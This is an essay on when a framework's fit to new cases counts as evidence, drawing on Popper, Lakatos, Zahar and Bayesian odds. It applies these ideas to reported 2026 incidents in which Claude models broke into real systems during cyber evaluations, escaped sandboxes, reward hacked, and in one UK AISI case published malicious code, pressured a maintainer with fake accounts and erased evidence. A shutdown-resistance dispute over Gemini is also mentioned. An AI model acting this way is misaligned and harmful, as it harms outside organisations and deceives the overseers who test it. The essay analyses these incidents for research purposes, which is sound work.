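# When an AI safety framework's success at explaining new cases counts as evidence for it

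## What it means for a framework to fit a case

Researchers and companies use frameworks to explain why AI systems misbehave and to judge how dangerous those systems are. A framework is a set of general claims and terms that people apply to many cases, and a case is any incident, experiment or observation that someone wants to explain. When a framework explains a new case, its supporters usually count that as evidence for it. They may be right, because a correct framework should explain new cases, but an incorrect framework will also explain them if its terms can be stretched to fit.

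Suppose a framework's central claim is that AI systems under pressure protect their goals. An engineer orders a model to abandon its task, and the model refuses. This fits the framework because the model protected its task. Another model gets the same order and abandons its task at once. This also fits, once someone suggests that the model complied to protect its goal from retraining.

The outcomes were opposite, and the only thing that changed between them was what "protect" referred to. Binding means deciding which features of a case a framework's terms refer to, and re-binding means deciding this again for each case. The strategic reading of the compliant model could be true, but the engineer chose it to fit the outcome. If the engineer had decided beforehand that "protect" meant refusing, the compliant model would have counted against the claim. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or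 Instruction Ambiguity* examines a real dispute of this kind, over whether Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown to preserve itself or because its instructions were unclear. To separate the two readings, the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, and the resistance vanished.

### Known beforehand, or used in the building

People accommodate a result when they use it to build or adjust an explanation that fits it. An explanation predicts a result when it fits the result and nobody used the result to build or adjust the explanation, even if everyone already knew about the result.

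In the early philosophical literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a prediction was a consequence of a theory that nobody had yet verified when the theory was constructed. Many people found it odd that the standing of evidence should depend on when it was verified. The usual counterexample is Mercury's orbit. Its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, shifts slowly, and astronomers knew this well before Einstein finished general relativity, his theory of gravity. The philosopher Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that Einstein had not used the shift in constructing the theory. If he was right, the shift was a prediction in a different sense, which is not the everyday one either: the theory implied it but was not constructed using it.

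Nobody can build a theory around a result that nobody knows, so the distinction between known and unknown results can differ from the distinction between used and unused results only when the result was known. A researcher who publishes a theory a week after a famous incident may have built it around the incident or may have written it years earlier. The publication date does not settle which, and the researcher may not know either, since people can tailor a theory to a fact without noticing. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, one proposal uses what the theorist knew at the time as the best available proxy for what the theorist used.

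### Three kinds of safety framework

Failure means something different for a theory of how AI systems behave, a theory of how accidents happen, and a scheme for judging whether a system is safe.

The simplest case is a theory of behaviour, such as the invented framework above. It fails when a system meets the theory's conditions but does something the theory ruled out.

Accident theories explain disasters by how people, machines and procedures interact. They mostly describe tendencies, so a single accident is not enough to confirm one, nor a single year without accidents to refute it. Such a theory fails if accidents are just as common where the supposed cause is absent. Checking this means studying organisations that had no accident, which accident investigators seldom have a reason to do.

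A framework for judging safety can fail by clearing a dangerous system or condemning a safe one. One example of such a framework is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A framework can also fail through its premises. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sorts general claims about AI by whether they are "felicitous falsehoods", meaning claims that are not strictly true but true enough to reason with. One of the claims is that capability grows with computing power and data. The paper accepts this for the past but notes that the trend may not hold all the way to superintelligence. Another is that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success, should be modelled as seeking power. A single exception does not refute premises like these, because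 nobody claimed they were exactly true. But unless someone specifies how large a departure would make them no longer true enough, exceptions can accumulate without counting against them.

A single case can fit all three kinds of framework. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The task was to break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic explained in July that its prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the evaluation. A theorist of model behaviour can explain this case as the reckless pursuit of a goal. An accident theorist can explain it by the gap between two organisations that each assumed something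 about the other's set-up. A critic of the company's safety process can cite the break-ins, while a defender can cite the company's later search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan and found no other incident as severe.

Anthropic also changed its own reading of the incidents. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the July verdict, "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model in a test. In September Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, on the grounds that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This change is not a fault, because Anthropic explained how it found the earlier reading wrong and replaced it with the new one. A framework would have gained no support from the inquiry if its users had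 kept both readings and counted the incidents as a success under each.

### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic complaint about theories that fit everything in *Science* (1957), a lecture on how his own views had formed. In Vienna in 1919 he worked with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child, and when Popper asked how he could be so sure, he cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also interpreted each earlier case in the light of the theory, and had then counted it as new support.

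Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, the turning of an impulse to a higher use. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. He came to see this as a weakness of the theories, though their admirers considered it a great strength.

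Popper's contrasting example was general relativity. Einstein had calculated that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so that stars near the Sun should appear slightly out of place. Astronomers can check this by photographing the stars around the Sun during a total eclipse and comparing them with photographs of the same stars at night. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been seriously undermined. Popper drew from this his criterion of falsifiability, that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He added that a confirmation should count only if it came from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he also wanted the criteria of refutation laid down beforehand, which in the terms used above means fixing the binding before the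 result came in. Later writers developed the idea of risky prediction through severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false, and likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a result is on rival hypotheses.

*100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (Crispino and Kennefick, 2019) recounts how astronomers on the eclipse expeditions of May 1919 compared three possible values for the deflection of starlight at the Sun's edge: zero, if gravity does not affect light; 0.87 arcseconds, which they credited to Newton; and 1.75 arcseconds, from general relativity. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) One team photographed the eclipse from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and another took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. In 1979 a group at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates by machine.

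| Telescope | Deflection found in 1919 (arcseconds) | Remeasured in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Príncipe astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.30 | |
| Sobral 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Sobral astrographic | 0.93 ± 0.50 or 1.52 ± 0.46 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The 4-inch telescope provided most of the evidence for general relativity from the 1919 eclipse. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) puts the chance that the telescope's result agrees with the Newtonian value at less than 1 in 1,000, against 10% for the cloudier Príncipe plates. If the measurement had clearly matched the Newtonian prediction of 0.87 arcseconds, Einstein's supporters could not have reinterpreted it as the 1.75 that general relativity predicted.

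### Why one failed expectation rarely settles the matter

Yet one of the three telescopes, the Sobral astrographic, gave 0.93, roughly the Newtonian answer. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, decided in consultation with the observer Charles Davidson to give that result no weight. Some later writers have suspected bias, but Crispino and Kennefick defend the decision. Davidson had found while developing the plates, before anyone analysed them, that the telescope had lost focus and distorted the star images, and he wrote in his diary that he doubted the plates would be of much use. The analysis then showed that the plates agreed with Newton only if the telescope's magnification had also changed a great deal during the eclipse. Assuming it had not, the plates gave 1.52, close to the 1979 figure.

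So the astronomers probably chose well. Still, they met an unwelcome number by blaming the instrument, and nothing in logic obliged them to blame the instrument instead of the theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made this point in general form some years earlier. A theory T implies nothing about a particular observation O by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about the instruments, the surroundings and the other forces at work:

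(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) together imply O.

If O does not occur, at least one item in the bracket is false, but it need not be T.

Duhem's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out, was an experiment by Léon Foucault on the speed of light. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Physicists took the result to favour the wave theory. Duhem replied that the experiment had refuted only the particle theorists' system as a whole, including their assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that physicists who cared enough could have rebuilt the system and still held that light consists of particles. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm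 Street can give up the belief that there are any, or can decide that this is a different street or that the scene is a hallucination. Quine thought some of these responses more sensible than others, but claimed that observation alone does not determine which to adopt.

When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also failed to match the theory, astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy remained until general relativity explained it. The reasoning was the same in both cases, but astronomers could tell the two assumptions apart because each had consequences they could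 check with a telescope. Popper came to accept that adjusting auxiliary assumptions is a normal part of science, and he and his former colleague Imre Lakatos both tried to say which adjustments are legitimate and which are ad hoc.

The same structure applies to the invented framework about protecting goals. To expect a refusal from a particular model, its defender must assume that the model has a goal, that the order threatens it, that the model registers the threat, and that the pressure is strong enough. If the model complies, any of these assumptions may be wrong. A defender who says "the model did not register the threat" is making an ordinary Duhemian repair, which an engineer can test. The defender keeps the old meaning of "protect" and admits that the expectation failed. If the defender instead redefines "protect" to cover compliance, they no longer have to admit a failed expectation.

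### Untestable, untested and false

Critics of a framework often switch between three charges that need different evidence: that no possible observation would count against it, that nobody can test it yet, and that it is false. Any of these can apply to the claim about protecting goals, depending on what "protect" means and which systems the claim covers. If "protect" includes both refusing and complying, the claim is unfalsifiable because it rules out nothing. If "protect" means refusing and the claim covers only systems far more capable than any that exist, it rules out a good deal, but nobody can check it yet. If "protect" means refusing and the claim covers every current model, a single model that complies makes it false, provided the auxiliary assumptions hold.

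Popper distinguished his criticisms of Marxism and psychoanalysis more carefully than many who cite him. He held that early Marxism had made testable predictions, which failed, and that its followers then reinterpreted both theory and evidence to save it. He called psychoanalysis untestable from the start, but added that Freud and Adler might well have seen certain things correctly. The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum disagreed that psychoanalysis was untestable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he objected that Popper had made up the example of the drowning child without drawing on Freud's clinical writings, and that Freud had named observations that would refute his theory, such as phobias in people whose sexual life was normal. Grünbaum considered the theory testable but badly supported, because analysts' suggestions contaminated the clinical evidence. His verdict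 is more damaging than Popper's and takes more work to reach, since the critic has to go through the evidence.

A court case in Arkansas shows the harm this confusion can do. In 1982 Judge William Overton struck down a state law on the teaching of creation science, giving as one reason that creation science was not falsifiable. The philosopher Larry Laudan agreed that it was bad science but thought this reason was backwards. He argued that creationists make claims scientists can test, and that the proper complaint is that those claims have failed the tests. The claim that the Earth is about 10,000 years old, for example, is very testable. *Creationism on Trial* defends the judge by reading his "not science" as "not good science". This reading saves the ruling, but only by giving up the literal meaning of "falsifiable".

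Claims can be hard to test for reasons other than vague terms. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examined the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They took no position on whether it is true. They pointed out that nobody should run the experiment unless already confident that the hypothesis is false, and that even indirect evidence tends to require building powerful AI. Theoretical models are little easier to use. An informative model must, among other conditions, let the agent dismantle almost anything in its environment and include outcomes that stand for extinction, and each condition makes the model harder to solve. The real world meets these conditions, but nobody can analyse it rigorously. Kovarik and colleagues concluded that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if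 it exists, though they left open that researchers could split the question into manageable parts. The hypothesis could still be contradicted in principle, if an AI pursued a badly specified goal without limit and people survived. Vagueness is also part of the difficulty, because they deliberately left the claim loosely defined.

Public arguments easily confuse the charge that a framework is unfalsifiable with the charge that it contradicts itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that arguments for existential risk from AI are unfounded speculation because they are unfalsifiable and because they contradict themselves, imagining a machine that can destroy the world but is derailed by simple bugs. A real contradiction would refute the arguments without any observation, so that part of his case does not need the charge of unfalsifiability.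 Nor does unfalsifiability favour his side, because if no observation could bear on whether AI will destroy humanity, then none supports the belief that it won't.

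## How a framework is adjusted to fit a new case

When a case does not fit a framework, its defenders can change what a term refers to, add an auxiliary assumption, narrow the range of cases the framework covers, redescribe what happened, or say that the case did not test the framework. Each is sometimes the right response, but they have different drawbacks for the framework, and an outsider can detect some much more easily than others.

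### Five ways to absorb a case

Re-binding is the hardest adjustment to notice because it doesn't change the framework's wording. The only sign is that a word, such as "protect" in the invented claim about AI systems and their goals, means one thing in an earlier write-up and another in a later one. A reader can check for this by applying the new meaning to the old cases. If "protect" now means complying to avoid retraining, the models that refused become counterexamples. If the defender still counts those models as successes, the word has two meanings and the claim rules out neither refusal nor compliance.

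An added assumption is easier to spot, because someone has to state it. Suppose the defender says that the compliant model did not register the threat. The framework now fits the case better, but its account depends on one more claim that could be false, and two claims together are never more probable than either alone. Whether the better fit justifies the assumption depends on whether anyone can check the assumption without relying on the case that prompted it.

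Narrowing a framework's scope reduces the number of cases it can explain. A defender who limits the claim to very capable models can no longer apply it to weaker ones, and should also stop citing the weaker ones that refused. Readers can spot this kind of narrowing when later statements of the claim contain an exception that earlier ones lack, and they can then test the exception. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that the misbehaviour in its hacking tests was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. It also gave its models simulated coding tasks outside security work, which they could not complete without probing or breaking the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst of the incidents, tried to escape in about 60% of runs. This model's misbehaviour is therefore not limited to security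 work, though it might be limited to tasks with no legitimate solution.

A defender who redescribes the outcome keeps the framework's terms but changes the record of the case, for instance by saying that the compliant model only appeared to comply. The framework then depends on a factual claim about that one event. If its defenders will redescribe any outcome that contradicts it, observation can no longer correct it. Redescription leaves two conflicting descriptions of the same case, often with dates. Anthropic's July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described Claude as believing that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

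Anyone who declares that a case was no test should stop counting it as evidence either way, and must also discard any favourable result obtained under the same conditions. This leaves a gap in the evidence, and a reader should ask when someone first recorded the reason for it. The decision to discard the Sobral astrographic plates looks reasonable because of Davidson's early diary note, but philosophers still argue about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deborah Mayo holds that the claim of a faulty instrument itself passed a severe test, while Robert Hudson finds historical grounds for doubting it.

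A common reason to discard a case involving a language model is that the model thought it was in a simulation, so its bad behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in a real situation. The same rule would also discount its good behaviour in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models. In simulated replications, Mythos 5 often attacked even where it stated, when the researchers asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

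### Lakatos's core and belt

Lakatos judged whole series of adjustments instead of single ones, and he called the unit he judged a research programme. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep throughout, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they change to reconcile the core with the data. Each change produces a new theory, so the programme produces a sequence T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, in which a later theory may explain something that contradicted an earlier one. For astronomers using Newton's theory, the laws of motion and gravitation were the core, and the assumed number of planets was part of the belt.

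Every research programme adjusts its auxiliary assumptions, so adjustment alone doesn't count against one. Lakatos called a programme theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if such predictions come true. He called it degenerating if it only explains facts after others have found them. Proposing Neptune was progressive in both senses, while proposing Vulcan was progressive only theoretically. If astronomers had then added that Vulcan was invisible, the programme would have stopped being progressive in either sense.

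Lakatos compared rival programmes over the long run, so by his standard one unsuccessful period is not enough to reject a programme. This gives young frameworks the time they may need to produce testable predictions. But Lakatos set no deadline for those predictions, so his standard is less useful to someone who must decide now whether to rely on a framework.

Adding an assumption changes a programme's belt of auxiliary assumptions but leaves its core alone. Re-binding, which gives a central term a new meaning, causes particular trouble because it replaces the core while keeping its wording. A defender can then sincerely believe that the programme has kept the same core all along.

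### Zahar's three senses of "ad hoc"

Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody can test it independently. Zahar, in the same 1973 paper in which he discussed Mercury, distinguished three faults:

- A hypothesis is ad hoc₁ if it has no new consequences compared with the theory it replaces.
- It is ad hoc₂ if it has new consequences but nobody has verified any of them, either because nobody has tested them or because the tests went against it.
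- It is ad hoc₃ if it comes from changing the auxiliary assumptions in a way that goes against the spirit of the programme, meaning its own guidance on how to develop its theories.

The three kinds of ad hoc adjustment can overlap, as the case of phlogiston shows. Chemists once held that a burning substance gives off a material called phlogiston, so it should get lighter. But some substances, including metals, get heavier. To explain this, some defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. If they assigned the weight separately for each substance to match the measurements, the proposal had no new consequences and was ad hoc₁. If phlogiston always had negative weight, everything that burns should get heavier, but chemists knew that many things get lighter. That version had a testable consequence that was false, which comes closer to ad hoc₂. Both versions were also ad hoc₃, because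 they did not fit with chemists' other beliefs, including that no material substance has negative weight.

A hypothesis can lose the second fault when someone checks its new consequences. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to reconcile existing physics with an anomaly in radioactive decay, and some later writers have used it as an example of an ad hoc rescue. Physicists detected the particle in 1956. Some philosophers see little point in a general theory of ad hocness, because such verdicts change and judgements of coherence depend partly on taste. Zahar's distinctions still help critics specify whether a hypothesis has no new consequences or has some that nobody has checked, since the two complaints call for different replies.

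### Lipton on fudging

Negative weight looks absurd now, but the chemists who proposed it presumably found it tolerable. The philosopher Peter Lipton based an argument for predictivism on this kind of misjudgement. A theorist who knows the result has to make the theory fit it, and is tempted to force the fit if the theory offers no natural one. Lipton called this fudging, and it isn't possible when the theorist does not know the result.

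Lipton argued that how a theory came about matters even though readers can inspect the finished theory for forced parts, because people are imperfect judges of how well an adjustment fits with the rest of a theory. The scientist who made the adjustment may find it natural when colleagues do not, and so may think the theory is better supported than it is. If so, the fact that someone fitted the theory to the result is a reason to suspect a fudge, even when nobody can point to the flaw.

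The history of an adjustment is useful evidence only because people cannot see exactly how natural the adjustment is. The worse they are at judging this, the more the history matters. When testing a framework, it therefore helps to ask someone who does not know the outcome of a case what the framework would lead them to expect.

### What Anthropic found in the Claude incidents

The assessment Anthropic published in September covers seven test runs with four models. The company identified two recurring problems. It defined biased reasoning as selectively interpreting evidence in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence.

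The models behaved quite differently. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository after a long effort, and mostly described the internet as simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but took the company to be part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and later stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

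Mythos 5's reasoning is an example of a hypothesis that was made to fit every case. It interpreted real web domains as signs of a very elaborate simulation, and real security scanners as scripted actors. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh instances of the same model, which labelled 79% of the pieces as likely to come from real systems. The model's reasoning during the incident clearly reached that conclusion for about 1%. This resembles the gap Lipton described between a committed judge and a detached one, but the two figures exaggerate it for two reasons. The fresh instances answered a direct question, whereas the original reasoning did not address the question in 27% of cases. They also saw each piece without its context, which included the prompt's false assurance that there was no internet access.

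The inquiry also weakened the evidence that more advanced models respond more appropriately. In July, Anthropic had noted that only the most recent model stopped on realising that its target was real, which was consistent with that pattern, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers later re-ran that model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

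They used the same method, re-running a model after editing the transcript, to find out what the behaviour depended on:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Carried on in about 45% of re-runs, with or without them |
| Mythos 5 | An outright statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
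| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Engaged with the target in 67% of re-runs, against 69% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target system forbidding access | Engaged in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Internal research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Gave up in every re-run within four turns of finding its target down |

### Three accounts of the same incidents

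The following comparison is an illustration. Anthropic did not set out to test these three accounts against one another, and each is simplified here.

The foreign-goals account, which is related to the "alien drives" view in the dispute over AI catastrophe, holds that training gives models aims nobody intended. Its defender can point to Mythos 5's attempts to obtain money and credentials, and take "foreign goal" to mean gathering resources. The imitation account holds that models have learned from human writing how people cut corners and talk themselves into things. Its defender can take "human recklessness" to mean the way Mythos 5's answers changed. When researchers paused the transcript soon after the model had committed to its plan and asked about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. When they asked at the point where it published the software, it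 almost never did. The over-persistence account holds that training that rewards finished tasks produces models that keep going when they should stop. Its defender can note that in three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems only after its assigned target had gone down or its attempts on the target had failed.

All three fit, then, once someone has chosen what to look at. They do not fit every reported fact equally well.

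The foreign-goals account has trouble explaining the absence of concealment, the absence of any aim beyond the exercise, and the research model's readiness to quit. A system with its own goals has little reason to give up its access as soon as someone offers it a way out. A defender could broaden "concealment", which Anthropic used to mean hiding evidence of actions, to include hiding doubts. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the question was private, against 13% otherwise. Counting this as concealment is not absurd, though Anthropic considered the effect small. A defender who does so should explain why hiding doubts suggests a foreign goal more than an ordinary wish to continue.

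Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just an evaluation, which is hard for the imitation account to explain. Mythos 5 also took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them, a mistake few people would make in 2026. The models also behaved very differently in a simulated version of the exercise, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. If both learned from much the same human writing, anyone defending the account needs an extra assumption about how later training brings out the imitation in one model and suppresses it in another.

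Over-persistence fits the incidents best, and it was not devised to explain them. In April 2026, months before Anthropic found the incidents, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quoted the company describing similar behaviour in an earlier model as "attempts to solve a user-provided task at hand by unwanted means". But over-persistence does not obviously predict that Opus 4.7 would mostly hold back when a notice forbade access, or that the research model would quit as soon as it had permission. A defender can say that the tendency is strong enough to override doubts but too weak to override explicit instructions. Its strength is then what the philosopher John Worrall calls a free parameter, set here using the results. The account also stays close to Anthropic's own definition of recklessness, so it fits well partly because it restates the finding.

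The incident at UK AISI is another case for all three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain the behaviour. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The Record reported that when a user exposed the code, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence.

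Unlike the earlier incidents, this one involved concealment. Anyone who counted the absence of concealment as evidence against foreign goals must now count its presence as evidence for them, at least slightly, because if a fact makes an account less likely, the opposite fact must make it more likely. A defender of over-persistence can answer that the deception was just another step towards finishing the task, and this may well be true. But if over-persistence fits concealment and openness equally well, neither can be evidence for it.

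### Adjustments that bring new tests

Some of Anthropic's explanations came after the event but could still have been proved wrong. The company suspected that Mythos 5 continued largely because it had already started, which it called a momentum effect. Taken alone, this explanation fits any long run of bad behaviour. But it also implies that a reminder of the task's limits should work less well the more of the model's own activity follows it, which nobody had yet observed. When researchers inserted such a reminder at different points, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs if the reminder came last, 55% if one turn followed it, and 40% if three did. Equal rates would have counted against the explanation. In Zahar's terms, the hypothesis had a new consequence that turned out to be true.

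Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its training scores success, explains much of why some models try to leave a sandbox more readily than others. If so, a model that has learned to reward hack should go further in such attempts than similar models that haven't. The company tested this in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is decent evidence that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that it produced the real incidents, because Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked.

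Another suggestion was that Mythos 5 was prone to biased reasoning because Anthropic had dropped some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. To test this, researchers resumed the model's training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

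There was evidence against one explanation that Anthropic might have found convenient, which was that reinforcement learning had directly rewarded biased reasoning. If it had, the habit should have grown during training, but the share of Mythos 5 training episodes that showed mild forms of it fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% late. Anthropic concluded that its training did not obviously encourage the habit, and it found no definitive root cause.

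## How much a good fit is worth when a framework is flexible

Foreign goals, imitation and over-persistence each fitted the Claude incidents once someone had chosen what to look at. What such a fit is worth depends on how easily the framework would have fitted some other outcome. For frameworks that come with probabilities, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer. For two rival frameworks, C and F, and a body of evidence E, its odds form is:

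P(C | E) / P(F | E) = [P(C) / P(F)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | F)]

P(C | E) is the probability that framework C is right given the evidence E. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if C is right divided by its probability if F is right. The odds of C against F after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Two people who start with different opinions about the frameworks can agree on the ratio.

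### Five cases and two frameworks

This example uses made-up numbers. Two frameworks compete to explain five cases, each with four possible outcomes. For instance, a model ordered to abandon its task might refuse, comply, stall or lie. In each case, the committed framework, C, gives one outcome a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The flexible framework, F, gives each outcome a probability of 0.25, because its users can interpret its terms to fit any of the four and nothing in it favours one of them.

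If a case turns out as C led people to expect, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.25, or 2.8. If it turns out any other way, the ratio is 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. If the cases are independent, the ratios multiply, so five cases that turn out as expected give a combined ratio of 2.8⁵, or about 172.

| Hits for C, out of five | Likelihood ratio, C to F | Chance of this score if C is right | Chance of this score if F is right |
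|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 172 | 16.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 25 | 36.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 30.9% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13.2% | 26.4% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 2.8% | 39.6% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 23.7% |

F's users can explain all five cases in every row, yet the evidence favors C even when C misses one or two. A perfect record is therefore a poor guide to which framework is better. Someone who began by thinking F ten times as probable as C should think C about 17 times as probable as F after C gets all five cases right. But even if C is right, it has an 83% chance of missing at least one of five cases, so a critic who drops it at the first miss will usually be rejecting a correct framework.

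F gains support relative to C when C misses three or more times, but only because C predicted badly. The likelihood ratio between F and the hypothesis that each outcome is a matter of chance, with all four equally likely, is exactly 1 whatever happens, so no run of cases can count for or against F in that comparison.

These figures depend heavily on the cases being independent. If all five came from one test set-up and were bound to turn out alike, they would count as one case, and C's advantage after five hits would be 2.8 instead of 172. Real incidents that share a model or a faulty prompt fall somewhere in between.

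### Choosing the binding afterwards

A defender of F could object to the figure of 0.25 by arguing that F, properly understood, implied exactly what happened in all five cases. On this reading, the five outcomes had a probability of 1 under F, compared with 0.7⁵, or 0.168, under C, so they seem to favor F by about 6 to 1.

The defender has compared C with one version of F and ignored how improbable that version was at the start. There were four ways to bind F's terms in each of the five cases, so F has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, one for every possible sequence of outcomes. If nothing in F favoured any of them, each had 1/1,024 of F's prior probability (its probability before the evidence). The results eliminate 1,023 versions. The remaining version fits perfectly, so it contributes 1 × 1/1,024, which equals 0.25⁵, the probability F gave the results before anyone chose a binding. C's advantage is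 still 172 to 1, because choosing the binding afterwards improves the fit by a factor of 1,024 and reduces the prior by the same factor.

The philosopher Colin Howson made the point in general form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose one theory implies a result outright, while a rival has a free parameter and implies the result only when that parameter is set to a₀. The version of the rival with a₀ filled in implies the general version, but not the other way round, so the filled-in version must be less probable. If the two theories started out equally probable, the one that didn't need a parameter set ends up at least as probable as the filled-in rival, and quite possibly more so. Howson concluded that people who think prediction has special power are really noticing a difference in prior probabilities.

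The defender might reply that the 1,024 versions were never equally plausible. Perhaps the ordinary meaning of F's terms gave the observed outcome in each case a probability of 0.6. Then F gave the five results a probability of 0.6⁵, or 0.078, and the results favor C by only about 2 to 1. If true, this is a fair reply, but it makes F a committed framework too, and F's users would have had to count every miss against it. They can't raise a version's prior after seeing which version fit the results.

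However, Bayes' rule prevents people from cheating only if they keep to the priors they had. In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) imagines a creationist who gradually lowers her confidence in creationism as the evidence for Darwin accumulates. Then she receives what she takes to be a message from God and resets all her probabilities to where they began. Worrall complains that nothing in pure Bayesian theory makes this irrational.

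C's supporters are open to the same suspicion. There are also 1,024 possible lists of five favoured outcomes, and someone who had seen the results could have picked the list that matched them and called it a commitment. C should get its 172 only if the list follows from C's own claims, or if whoever drew it up did not use the results.

A choice that users make once weakens the evidence from a good fit far less than one they make afresh for every case. Suppose F's users must keep a single binding throughout, and all five cases turn out the same way, as C led people to expect. F then has only four versions, each with a quarter of its prior, and one of them fits all five cases. F therefore gave the results a probability of 0.25, which is higher than C's 0.168. F can also fail under this rule, because a single case that differed from the rest would eliminate all four versions. Its users need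 the first case to settle the binding, and the other four then test it.

### What a fitted result supports

Physicists use data in this way all the time. Worrall's standard example is the wave theory of light in the mid-nineteenth century. According to the theory, light of a single colour consists of waves of some wavelength, but the theory did not specify the wavelength for any particular source, such as a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist could shine sodium light through two narrow slits and measure the pattern of light and dark fringes on a screen behind them. If the slits are a distance d apart, the screen is a distance D away, and the first fringe lies a distance X from the central one, the wavelength λ is:

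λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

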